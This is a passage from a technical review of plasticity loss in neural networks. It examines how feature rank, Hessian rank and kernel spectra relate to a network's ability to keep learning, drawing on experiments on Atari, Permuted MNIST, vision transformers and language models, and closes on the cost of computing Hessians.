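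Their explanation of how bootstrapping shrinks the rank starts with a bias in gradient descent. In a network of three linear layers, each singular value of the map from inputs to features changes at a rate proportional to its own size, other things being equal, so strong directions grow faster than weak ones. With fixed labels, the loss would still penalise the network for dropping a direction needed to fit them. With bootstrapping, once the estimates have nearly settled, the targets are almost the same as the network's previous outputs. If one round of training drops a weak direction and adds only a small error, the next round's targets come from a network without that direction. Little in the loss then pushes the network to restore it, so more directions are lost over successive rounds.

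Kumar and colleagues prove that a preference for low rank compounds under bootstrapping. Their proof assumes this preference, representing the bias of gradient descent by an explicit penalty on threshold rank, so it does not establish that real networks have it.

A second analysis avoids the penalty by treating the network as a kernel method, a simpler model whose fitted values are a linear function of its targets. After *k* rounds of bootstrapping, the estimates are a matrix times the rewards. In the simplest case, this matrix gives each direction a weight of 1 + *s* + … + *s*ᵏ⁻¹, where *s* is between 0 and 1 and depends on the direction. Directions with *s* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 both have weight 1 after the first round, but after ten rounds their weights are 6.5 and 2.0. The matrix's spectrum therefore becomes steeper and its effective rank falls. This result supports the account only indirectly,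 because the matrix converts rewards into estimates and is not the feature matrix.

The main experiments were offline, meaning that the agents learned only from recordings of earlier play. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard value network on Atari games and measured threshold rank on batches drawn from the recordings. After an initial period of learning, the rank dropped to the 20 to 100 out of 512 mentioned earlier. Scores generally fell with the rank, and both eventually collapsed. A dataset four times as large, with much broader coverage of each game, did not prevent the fall in rank, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. They found the same pattern with an algorithm designed to keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. When agents did collect their own data, taking more gradient steps per game step made the rank fall further and the scores worse.

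They come closest to testing the column-space argument in a gridworld, a maze small enough that the optimal values can be computed exactly. They fitted those values with a linear function of the network's features. As the rank collapsed, the fitting error rose steadily, and by the end of training the features could not predict the optimal values at all. The optimal values for Atari games are unknown, so there they could show only that the network fitted its own targets less well as the rank fell.

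Two controls help locate the cause of the rank collapse. The rank did not collapse when the network learned from the rewards that actually followed each action, without bootstrapping. It still collapsed when the network bootstrapped but was re-initialised before every round of training. This second result makes it harder to read rank as plasticity, because the features ended up low-rank even though every round began with a fully plastic network. A freshly initialised network has no damage from earlier training, so the low rank must have come from the targets and the way gradient descent fits them.

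### Rank, dead units and weights on Permuted MNIST

Dohare and colleagues applied the measurement to supervised learning, where the network influences neither its labels nor its data. They ran the Permuted MNIST experiment 30 times on networks with three hidden layers, and the average entropy rank of those layers decreased over the 800 tasks at every step size they plotted. The journal article plots the decrease but does not state its size. Over the same tasks, dead units accumulated and the weights grew.

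Their explanation resembles Kumar's, with successive tasks in place of rounds of bootstrapping. Training finds a low-rank solution to one task, which becomes the starting point for the next, and the rank falls a little more each time. They say this limits the solutions that the network can represent "immediately" at the start of a task, which leaves open what it could represent after its earlier layers had adapted.

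In plain training, all three quantities change as expected if each were harmful, so we cannot tell which ones are. Comparing training methods is more informative, and Dohare and colleagues repeated the experiment with several. L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Shrink and Perturb does the same and also adds random noise to the weights. Dropout switches off random units during training, online normalisation rescales each unit's activity, and the Adam optimiser adapts the step size for each weight. Continual backpropagation, their own method, re-initialises a tiny share of the least-used units as training goes on. The table compares each method with plain backpropagation.

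| Method | Feature rank | Dead units | Weights | Accuracy on late tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Lower | Keep increasing | Stop growing | Higher, but declining |
| Shrink and Perturb | Lower, though above L2 | Fewer | Stop growing | Higher, with almost no decline |
| Dropout | About the same | About the same | About the same | Lower |
| Online normalisation | Higher at first, then lower | Fewer at first, then more | Keep growing | Lower, after a better start |
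| Adam | Large early drop | Level off near 60% | About the same | Far lower |
| Continual backpropagation | Higher | Almost none | Stop growing | Higher, with no decline |

The results for Adam, online normalisation and continual backpropagation fit the idea that rank indicates plasticity, but those for L2 regularisation, Shrink and Perturb, and dropout do not. Plain backpropagation keeps a higher rank than L2 regularisation or Shrink and Perturb but loses more plasticity. Dropout matches plain backpropagation on all three indicators but performs worse, so Dohare and colleagues conclude that plasticity loss may have other causes. Weight growth is a better indicator in these results, because every method that stopped the weights growing also reduced plasticity loss. Continual backpropagation improves all three indicators at once, so its results don't show which one matters.

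In their other experiments, rank and performance fell together in quite different settings. On Incremental CIFAR they measured the threshold rank of the last hidden layer, which they call stable rank. It fell much further under standard training than under Shrink and Perturb or continual backpropagation, and standard training also lost the most accuracy relative to a retrained network. The rank fell even though the number of classes was growing. In a version of the ant problem with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. By the end, most units were dormant and the rank had dropped markedly. As in Kumar's experiments, the environment stayed the same throughout.

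### Larger agents and vision transformers

More recent studies find the same association in newer architectures. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) examines UniZero, an agent that learns several Atari games at once using a learned model of how the games work. The agent's performance on complex games collapsed as training went on, while the entropy rank of a hidden layer, measured on batches of 256 sequences, declined.

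The most detailed measurements come from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*, trained a 12-block model on 200 tasks, each with five classes from CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy over the tasks was 0.590, 14.9% below that of a model they re-initialised before every task. The continually trained model did worse even though it had already seen most of the classes in the later tasks, since each class appears in about ten of the 200 tasks on average.

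Sun and colleagues tracked the entropy rank of each block. It stayed fairly stable in the shallow blocks but fell quickly and persistently in the deeper ones, where the weights also grew fastest. At every depth, the feed-forward networks had lower rank and faster weight growth than the attention modules, and they gradually accumulated inactive units. The least stable part of attention was the value matrix, which determines what information each patch passes on. The query and key matrices, which determine where the information goes, were more stable.

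The column-space argument has a gap because earlier layers can, in principle, make up for low-rank features by learning new ones. But when Sun and colleagues froze the first 11 blocks of their 12-block model and trained only the rest, accuracy was better than when all 12 blocks could change. This was perhaps because, as they suggest, conflicting tasks kept disrupting useful features.

They also tried several remedies. Continual backpropagation, which did well on Permuted MNIST, brought only marginal gains when they applied it to the feed-forward networks. TRAC, an optimiser that continually adjusts the overall step size, improved accuracy substantially and kept the rank higher in both shallow and deep blocks. It also limited weight growth, so these results do not isolate the effect of rank any better than the earlier ones. Stronger evidence would come from penalties that act directly on feature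 rank, which a later section covers, along with larger tests in which rank and performance do not change together.

### Language models

Few studies seem to have measured feature rank in language models during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and even fewer have then tested how well the same model learns something new.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed an 8-billion-parameter model through three stages of training after pretraining. They computed the entropy rank from the squared singular values of the last layer's features for the final token of each text. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems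 with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of that last stage, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. This suggests that its answers had become less varied, but it does not show a loss of plasticity, because they did not train the model on anything further.

Li and colleagues also found that rank collapses at the very start of pretraining, expands two- to threefold, and then contracts again while the model gets better at questions that depend on long contexts. When they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the later checkpoints, which had higher rank, fitted the fine-tuning data better but did no better on a related dataset. This experiment comes closer to testing plasticity, but the later checkpoints had also had more pretraining, which could by itself explain the better fit.

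Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* that low feature rank predicts poor learning later on. In one sequence of fine-tuning stages, normalised entropy rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while the score after a fixed amount of training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. These figures deserve little weight because they come from five checkpoints in a single sequence, with no measure of uncertainty or correction for the steady decline that both series share. Liu and colleagues describe a regression that would address this but give no results from it.

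Other studies measure the rank of weight matrices rather than of features. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and computed the entropy rank of the output weights, which turn the features into a score for every token. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code. The best performers tended to have high rank, but many models with equal or higher rank did much worse, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that rank does not reliably predict the fine-tuning loss. This doesn't contradict the column-space argument, since the output weights are what retraining can change.

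*GRRR* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish the rank of weights from the rank of features. Across 29 steps of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the singular values of the weight matrices barely changed, even when the model's behaviour changed. Feature rank did change in Li's model during the same kinds of training, so weight rank is probably a poor substitute for it.

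*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trains one half-billion-parameter model on maths problems, then Python programs, then general questions, with 20 passes through each. It measures the effective rank of the part of the output layer tied to each task. The part for the task in training grew stronger, while the parts for the other two deteriorated. Later tasks became slightly harder to fit, but the loss of plasticity was limited. Three tasks may be too few, since in the multilingual experiments of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the 106-million-parameter model began to deteriorate only after it had gone through its eight languages about eight times.

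Those multilingual experiments would be a good place to measure feature rank, because they establish a loss of plasticity and follow it over a long period. None of the indicators they track consistently matches the loss. The 12-million-parameter model, for example, lost more plasticity than the larger ones, yet its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer's feed-forward network became dormant. Features can still pass through such a layer intact, because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so this dormancy need not mean a severe loss of rank.

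## Why the rank of the Hessian is read as the ability to keep learning

The Hessian covers every weight in the network, so its rank depends on the earlier layers as well. Feature rank leaves out those layers' ability to learn new features.

If the weights move by a small amount δ, the gradient changes from *g* to roughly *g* + *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian. The first step of gradient descent follows *g*, the second adds a multiple of *Hg*, the third a multiple of *H*²*g*, and so on. All these vectors except *g* lie in the column space of *H*, whose dimension is the rank. If the rank is 100, training can therefore explore at most 101 independent directions, even in a network with a million weights. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) uses the same formula for the gradient to motivate studying the column space. Lewandowski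 and colleagues argue informally that a lower rank leaves fewer directions in which to explore and learn the new task.

The argument holds only while the Hessian stays roughly constant, but the Hessian changes over a long training run. Also, as with feature rank, a limited number of directions may still be enough for the next task.

### Sharpness and the number of curved directions

The first curvature account of plasticity loss concerned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rather than rank. Lyle and colleagues started two copies of a network from the same random weights, then trained one on changing targets and moved the other in random directions with steps of the same length. They then computed the Hessian of a probe loss whose targets were each network's current outputs shifted by random amounts. The largest eigenvalue grew in both networks, but the outlying eigenvalues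 grew much faster in the trained one, so distance from the initial weights can't explain the whole change.

Sharpness matters because gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At a learning rate of 0.01, the largest eigenvalue must stay below 200. If it rises to 400, the learning rate has to be halved, and progress in every other direction then takes about twice as many steps. This fits Lyle and colleagues' tests on random targets, in which later copies of a network learned more slowly and erratically but did not get stuck at a higher loss.

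However, sharpness alone is a poor explanation of plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues describe a test on Atari agents in which sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, was very effective at lowering the largest eigenvalue. Resetting parts of the network still worked better, although it left the curvature significantly higher. Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, found that penalising sharpness had no significant effect on plasticity loss. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, compared two networks whose sharpness rose, and only one failed catastrophically. By contrast, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports that gradual task changes both keep the largest eigenvalue low and preserve plasticity, but this correlation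 doesn't show whether the low eigenvalue is what preserves plasticity.

Counting curved directions is different from measuring how strongly they curve, but the strength of the curvature can affect the count. A Hessian with 100 eigenvalues of 1 has a threshold rank of 99. If one eigenvalue grows to 10,000 and the rest stay at 1, the threshold rank falls to 1, although no direction has become flatter. The epsilon-rank with a cut-off of 0.5 would still be 100.

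Which count is more useful depends on the learning rate. The new eigenvalue forces the learning rate below 0.0002. If the rate was 0.01 before, the other 99 directions now learn at least 50 times more slowly, so the fall in threshold rank reflects a real loss of plasticity. An optimiser that rescaled each direction separately could avoid most of that loss.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual term

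The loss can curve for two reasons: it is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are curved functions of the weights. The chain rule separates the two. For *N* examples,

*H* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *J*ₙᵀ*C*ₙ*J*ₙ + (1/*N*) Σₙ Σₒ *s*ₙₒ ∇²*z*ₙₒ.

Here *z*ₙₒ is output *o* for example *n*, and *s*ₙₒ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The Jacobian *J*ₙ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. *C*ₙ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ∇²*z*ₙₒ contains those of the output with respect to the weights. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second is the residual term, which is zero when the network fits every example exactly, because the slopes *s*ₙₒ are then zero.

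The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, in successive linear layers. For an input of 1 it outputs *ab*, and its loss is ½(*ab* − *y*)² for a target *y*. The Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (*b*², *ab*) and (*ab*, *a*²). The residual term has zeros on its diagonal and the error, *ab* − *y*, in both off-diagonal entries.

| Weights | Target | Gauss-Newton eigenvalues | Residual-term eigenvalues | Hessian eigenvalues |
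|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 1 | 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | −1 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | 4, −2 |
| *a* = *b* = 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

When the weights and the target are all 1, the network has learned its task and its Hessian has rank 1. Changing the target to −1 raises the rank to 2 without changing the weights. The residual term causes the whole increase and also gives the Hessian a negative eigenvalue, since the Gauss-Newton matrix has none under squared error or cross-entropy.

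When both weights are zero, the Hessian still has full rank, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves. A high Hessian rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. The rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix does reflect the problem. It is 0 because, to first order, a small change in either weight doesn't alter the output. This is one argument for measuring the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the full Hessian.

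### Low rank before any training

A low Hessian rank is not in itself a sign of damage, because even a freshly initialised network has one. Singh and colleagues derived rank formulas for deep linear networks, in which every unit outputs a plain weighted sum. Let the layer widths, from input to output, be *m*₀, *m*₁, …, *m*_L, and let *q* be the smallest of *m*₀ + 1, *m*₁, …, *m*_L. If every layer has biases and the inputs vary in all *m*₀ directions, the number of flat directions is

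Σᵢ (*mᵢ* + 1 − *q*)(*mᵢ*₊₁ − *q*), with *i* running from 0 to *L* − 1.

They proved related upper bounds and checked this exact count numerically, by computing full Hessians of small networks.

A linear network with 49 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs has 92,410 parameters, and *q* is 10. The formula gives 40 × 190 + 191 × 190 + 191 × 190 + 191 × 0 = 80,180 flat directions. Before training, the rank is therefore 12,230, or 13% of the maximum.

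The share also depends on network size. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to 400 units raises the rank to 24,230 and the number of parameters to 344,810, so the share falls to 7%. It falls because the rank grows roughly in proportion to the widths, while the number of weights grows roughly with their squares. The lower share doesn't imply that the wider network is half as plastic, so only changes within one architecture are informative.

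Real networks are nonlinear, and their Hessians have many tiny eigenvalues where the linear formula predicts zeros, but these make little difference in practice. Singh and colleagues reconstructed the Hessian of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units with an error of 0.002%, using only as many eigenvectors as the rank predicted by the linear formula.

Successful learning lowers the rank further. As the errors approach zero, so does the residual term, leaving only the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the linear example, that matrix has rank 500, the number of weights and biases in a single layer from 49 inputs to ten outputs. If the network could fit its targets perfectly, its Hessian rank would fall from 12,230 to 500, a drop of 96%, without harming its ability to learn. Singh and colleagues saw the same kind of decline in a non-linear network as it learned a subset of MNIST.

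### Why researchers wait for the new task

A Hessian measured at the end of a task reflects both the disappearance of the errors and any lasting change in the weights. Lewandowski and colleagues measure it just after the switch to a new task, when the errors have returned but the weights have not yet moved. It then describes the curvature of the new task's loss at the point where training will start. Comparing these measurements across successive tasks shows what earlier training has done to the weights, provided that the tasks are equally difficult and equally new.

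Incremental CIFAR doesn't meet the second condition. When the last five classes arrive, the network has already trained on the other 95, so most of its errors are still small. Prakash and colleagues point out that the spectrum at this stage is almost the same as at the end of the previous task. They found that Hessian rank was less clearly related to performance across all 20 stages than on the other benchmarks, though the relation was clearer across the first ten. The tasks also get harder, which makes the comparison less clear even though they scored each network against a fresh one.

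### Curvature and error on four benchmarks

The hypothesis that plasticity loss is a loss of curved directions came from Lewandowski and colleagues' comparison of four activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's weighted input into its output. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Leaky ReLU also leaves positive inputs unchanged but multiplies negative ones by a fraction. Tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, and the identity leaves every input unchanged, which makes the whole network linear.

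The researchers used 1,280 MNIST images and redrew the labels for every task. With so few images, a linear network could memorise any labels. The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks learned the first tasks but eventually did worse than the linear network, which kept a low error throughout. The linear result surprised the researchers because training a deep linear network is itself a non-linear process. It suggested that the curvature introduced by the activation functions caused the loss of plasticity. The tanh network also seemed to keep its plasticity at first, but lost it in a longer run. As it did, its Hessian rank fell while its feature rank stayed constant.

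The main experiments covered Permuted MNIST, Random Label MNIST, Random Label CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet. Random Label CIFAR-10 applies the Random Label MNIST rule to 38,400 small colour photographs. The networks for the two MNIST problems had three hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 40,000 steps per task. The networks for the photographs had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and one ordinary layer of 512 units. Hessian rank here means threshold rank, estimated from per-example gradients.

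On all four benchmarks, Hessian rank tended to fall in the non-linear networks as their error rose. On the full Random Label MNIST set, the linear network was too simple to memorise the labels, so its error was high from the start but did not rise. Networks with leaky ReLU kept their plasticity for longer than those with the other activation functions, but never regained the curved directions they had lost. A network can evidently work with a reduced rank for some time, which makes it hard to say at what rank it will stop learning well.

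The Hessian also helped with a puzzle about leaky ReLU. Updates grew as the network lost plasticity, when they might be expected to shrink. Larger gradients could not be the reason, because the gradient at the start of each task shrank. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore measured how closely the gradient *g* aligned with *Hg*, after setting the small singular values of *H* to zero. The alignment was weaker for leaky ReLU than for ReLU. They infer that leaky ReLU spreads its updates over more directions, and that this explains their size. However, the alignment is a single number per task, so it cannot establish how the updates grew during the thousands of steps that followed.

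Lewandowski and colleagues varied the width of networks with four hidden layers and the depth of networks with 800 units per layer. More width or depth delayed the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it, and the error levelled off at a slightly lower value. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on Random Label CIFAR-10, with only 20 passes per task. Its error fell over the first few tasks and then rose as its Hessian rank declined. With a regulariser that kept the distribution of the weights close to the initial one, the error stayed only slightly above the lowest level reached without it.

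More training per task did not prevent plasticity loss either. With 25 passes per task on Random Label MNIST, the network lost plasticity even though it had not overfitted the first few tasks. With 400 passes it still lost plasticity eventually, but levelled off at a lower error. Lewandowski and colleagues report that the decline in curvature matched the loss of plasticity in all these runs.

This breadth is the strength of their evidence. Feature rank, dormant units, weight norm and update norm each changed in the wrong direction for at least one activation function, and Hessian rank did not. But the evidence is correlational, and they say they do not know why networks lose curved directions. Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the measure, and Bekal and colleagues take a stable or rising Hessian rank as a sign of preserved plasticity. Rank and performance also do not always agree.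 Baveja and colleagues trained a network with L2 regularisation whose Hessian rank stayed high while its accuracy fell to chance.

### How fast an error shrinks

Prakash and colleagues offer what those experiments lack, a mechanism that links the eigenvalues to the speed of learning. They treat the network as linear in its weights for the duration of one task. Let *e* be the list of all its errors, with one entry for each output on each example, and let the loss be ½‖*e*‖². Stack the Jacobians of the examples into one matrix, *J*. The gradient is then *J*ᵀ*e*, and a step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η*J*ᵀ*e*. Because the outputs are linear in the weights, the errors change by −η*JJ*ᵀ*e*, so the new errors are

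(*I* − η*G*)*e*, with *G* = *JJ*ᵀ.

*G* is the neural tangent kernel. The part of the error along an eigenvector of *G* with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, and by (1 − ηλ)ᴷ after *K* steps. The same rule governs the output layer on its own, with the feature matrix in place of the Jacobian of the whole network.

Suppose that a useful direction is one in which the error shrinks to a fraction γ of its initial size within *K* steps. Solving (1 − ηλ)ᴷ ≤ γ for λ gives

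λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/*K*))/η ≈ −ln γ/(η*K*).

With η = 0.01, *K* = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, the cut-off is 0.69. A direction with this eigenvalue loses 99.9% of its error during the task. At an eigenvalue of 0.069, half the error remains, and at 0.0069, about 93% remains. Prakash and colleagues call the directions above the cut-off fast and the others slow. The number of fast directions is an epsilon-rank, and they call it spectral collapse when too few fast directions are left.

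Unlike a 99% threshold, the formula's cut-off defines a direction as flat relative to a learning rate and a number of steps. Doubling either one halves the cut-off. The derivation also assumes that the learning rate is small enough that ηλ does not exceed 1 in any direction. If the loss is an average over examples instead of a sum, the same cut-off applies to *G* divided by the number of examples.

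Kastner and colleagues start their account one step earlier, with the weight matrices, where small singular values weaken the gradients that reach earlier layers.

### From the kernel to the Hessian

The kernel *G* has one row per output per example, whereas the Hessian has one per weight. Under squared error the two are nevertheless closely related, and a weighted version of the kernel extends the relation to other losses. Let *C* contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the outputs, and let *A* = *C*^(1/2)*J*. Then

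- *AA*ᵀ = *C*^(1/2)*GC*^(1/2) is the loss-weighted kernel, and
- *A*ᵀ*A* = *J*ᵀ*CJ* is the Gauss-Newton matrix, up to the factor 1/*N*.

The kernel *AA*ᵀ and the Gauss-Newton matrix *A*ᵀ*A* have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose that *AA*ᵀ*u* = λ*u*, with λ and *u* not zero. Multiplying both sides by *A*ᵀ gives *A*ᵀ*A*(*A*ᵀ*u*) = λ(*A*ᵀ*u*). The vector *A*ᵀ*u* cannot be zero, because λ*u* would then be zero, so it is an eigenvector of *A*ᵀ*A* with eigenvalue λ. The same argument works in reverse. The kernel therefore has as many fast directions as the Gauss-Newton matrix has curved directions.

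This equality also limits how many eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix can be non-zero. For Permuted MNIST, Prakash and colleagues measured the spectrum on 2,000 images, in a network with ten outputs and 2,797,010 parameters. The kernel then has 20,000 rows, one for each output on each image, so at most 20,000 of the matrix's eigenvalues, or 0.7%, can be non-zero. Any further non-zero eigenvalues of the full Hessian must come from the residual term, to which the kernel argument does not apply.

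To test the theory, Prakash and colleagues built a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, for which the linear treatment is exact. They fixed the output weights and which inputs switch each unit on, so only the first layer's weights could learn. They proved that permuting the pixels doesn't change the kernel of such a network if it is infinitely wide. The inner product of two images stays the same when both are permuted in the same way, and the distribution of the random weights doesn't depend on pixel order. Permuting the pixels therefore cannot by itself destroy the fast directions.

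In this model, however, training cannot destroy them either, at least under squared error. The kernel depends on the inputs, the switches and the output weights, and training changes none of these. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel is constant and turn to cross-entropy, where *C* depends on the predictions. Over the tasks, the epsilon-rank of the weighted kernel fell along with training accuracy, while that of the unweighted kernel stayed fairly flat. The fall must therefore have come mainly from the network's predictions, through *C*, so it cannot illustrate the gradual loss of features that Prakash and colleagues blame for the collapse in ordinary networks.

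A low *C* does not always mean slow learning. Consider a classifier with one output, *z*, that gives the wrong class a probability *p* of 0.999. The curvature of its loss with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.001, which is about 1/250 of its value at *p* = ½. But the slope is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1. For a single example with kernel value *G* and small steps, *p* falls to ½ after about 8/(η*G*) steps, whereas an estimate from the initial curvature would be about 690/(η*G*).

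The discrepancy arises because the derivation for cross-entropy expands the loss around a chosen set of outputs. This expansion describes pure shrinkage only if the slope of the loss is zero at those outputs. Otherwise an extra term remains, as Prakash and colleagues note. At the start of a new task, a confident network is often wrong and the slope is far from zero, so the extra term can matter more than the curvature.

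### What the condition rules out

From the shrinkage rule, Prakash and colleagues derive a condition that any successful run must meet. Under squared error, let *L*₀ be the loss at the start of the task and *v* the loss that counts as success. The slow part of the error keeps more than a fraction γ of its length, and therefore more than γ² of its contribution to the loss. If the final loss is at most *v*, the slow directions can have contributed at most *v*/γ² at the start. As a share of the initial loss,

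fast share ≥ 1 − *v*/(γ²*L*₀).

The paper prints the last term with different powers, but this version follows from its own preceding steps.

The condition can rule something out only if *v* is below γ²*L*₀, which depends on the choice of γ. Otherwise, the right-hand side is zero or negative. In the table, success means reducing the loss to 1% of its initial value in 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

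| γ | Cut-off for λ | Fast share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.011 | at least 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | at least 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | at least 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | no requirement |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | no requirement |

Prakash and colleagues used γ = 0.001 in their linearised experiment. With that value, the condition rules anything out only if the target loss is less than a millionth of the initial loss, which few practical tasks require. With γ = 0.5 it is a real constraint, because at least 96% of the initial loss must lie in directions with eigenvalues above 0.069.

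Even then, the condition depends on where the error lies, not on how many fast directions there are. One fast direction is enough if the whole error points along it. The number matters when the errors point in random directions, as they roughly do with random labels. The expected share of the error along fast directions is then the number of those directions divided by the number of rows in the kernel, so about 96% of the kernel's eigenvalues would have to exceed the cut-off. Networks usually need far fewer fast directions with real labels, which follow patterns. Prakash and colleagues say that success becomes "statistically impossible" as the fast directions disappear, which is a fair description of the random case but not a proven result for other labels.

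### Spectral collapse on Continual ImageNet

The evidence from ordinary networks does not depend on the linear model. Prakash and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 2,000 Continual ImageNet tasks, without Dohare's resets of the output weights. They estimated the Hessian's spectrum at the start of a task and divided the number of eigenvalues above 0.03 by the number of parameters. Tasks that began with a higher ratio tended to end with higher test accuracy.

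The spectra show the same change in more detail. In one run with plain backpropagation, the eigenvalues formed a broad positive band at task 50, but by task 300 nearly all of them were close to zero, with a few isolated exceptions. In another comparison, the spectrum was wide at task 100 and collapsed at task 1,400. It stayed wide under training methods that preserved plasticity, including continual backpropagation and a regulariser that Prakash and colleagues designed for the purpose. Even a small loss of plasticity was visible in the spectrum on Permuted MNIST, where accuracy with L2 regularisation fell by about 1% over the 800 tasks and the eigenvalues covered a narrower range than those of the methods that did not decline.

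These results support a link between curvature and plasticity, but they don't test the cut-off formula, because the cut-off of 0.03 does not come from it. The best learning rate for plain backpropagation on Continual ImageNet was 0.0001. Each task lasted 20 passes in batches of 100, or 240 steps if a task has the usual 1,200 training images. With γ = 0.5, the formula then gives a cut-off of about 29. The optimiser also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. This multiplies the effective learning rate by roughly ten and lowers the cut-off to about 3. Even with momentum, training on a task would remove less than 1% of the error in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.03. According to the theory, many of the directions counted with the 0.03 cut-off are therefore useless for learning.

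On Permuted MNIST, where the learning rate was 0.01 and each task lasted 60,000 steps, the formula gives a very different cut-off, about 0.001 for γ = 0.5. A single fixed ε therefore cannot suit both benchmarks, or even two methods on the same benchmark if their learning rates differ. On Continual ImageNet, the best learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01 across methods. A stricter test would compute a separate cut-off for each run and check whether the resulting count tracks accuracy better than the count from a fixed cut-off.

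The order of events is also weaker evidence of causation than it first appears. Prakash and colleagues report that the collapse precedes the failure to learn, but they measure the spectrum at the start of a task and accuracy after training on it, so the measurements would come in that order whatever the cause. The evidence would be stronger if the spectrum narrowed several tasks before accuracy began to fall. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical and leave open why training drives the eigenvalues towards zero.

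## What the full Hessian costs and what Hessian-vector products can recover

Tests of the curvature account need the Hessian's eigenvalues, but the matrix's size grows with the square of the number of weights. Researchers can store and decompose it only for very small networks. For larger ones, they multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors without forming the full matrix. A modest number of these products gives the largest eigenvalues and some smooth measures of rank, but counting the eigenvalues just above zero is much harder.

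### Memory, time and repetition

A perceptron of the size used earlier to illustrate the rank formula, with 49 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs, has 92,410 parameters. Its Hessian therefore has 92,410², or about 8.5 billion, entries. In single precision, at four bytes each, they take up 34 GB, more than a 24 GB graphics card can hold. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would take 17 GB, but decomposing it also needs working space. The block of the Hessian for the output layer's 2,010 parameters takes up only 16 MB.

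The standard method for finding all the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with *P* rows takes about (4/3)*P*³ operations. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the memory by four and the time by eight. The table assumes a processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, which is optimistic for this kind of calculation.

| Matrix | Parameters | Memory | Time for all eigenvalues |
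|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer of the perceptron | 2,010 | 16 MB | 1 millisecond |
| Whole perceptron | 92,410 | 34 GB | 2 minutes |
| Prakash's Permuted MNIST network | 2,797,010 | 31 TB | 34 days |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 480 TB | 6 years |
| Billion-parameter model | 1 billion | 4 million TB | 4 million years |

For the perceptron, the obstacle is memory rather than time, since a machine with 128 GB of RAM could hold the full Hessian and decompose it in minutes. For ResNet-18, the calculation would take too much memory and time, and a larger machine would not help much.

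Plasticity studies repeat the computation many times because they track the spectrum over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Dohare and colleagues did 30 runs of 800 tasks, so measuring the perceptron's full spectrum once per task would take 24,000 decompositions, or about a month of computing. Decomposing only the output-layer blocks would take less than a minute. Lewandowski and colleagues shrank the MNIST images with a random projection to reduce the number of parameters, so that they could compute exact Hessian ranks and check an approximation against them.

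### Multiplying by a matrix that is never stored

A Hessian-vector product is the vector *Hv*, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction *v*. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994, in *Fast exact multiplication by the Hessian*, how to compute it exactly without forming *H*. In current software, the simplest version has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient *g* in the usual way, keeping a record of the calculation.
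2. Multiply *g* by the fixed vector *v* to get a single number, *g*ᵀ*v*.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to every weight, using a second backward pass.

Entry *i* of the result is the derivative of Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*v*ⱼ with respect to weight *i*. Since *v* is constant, this equals Σⱼ *H*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, which is entry *i* of *Hv*.

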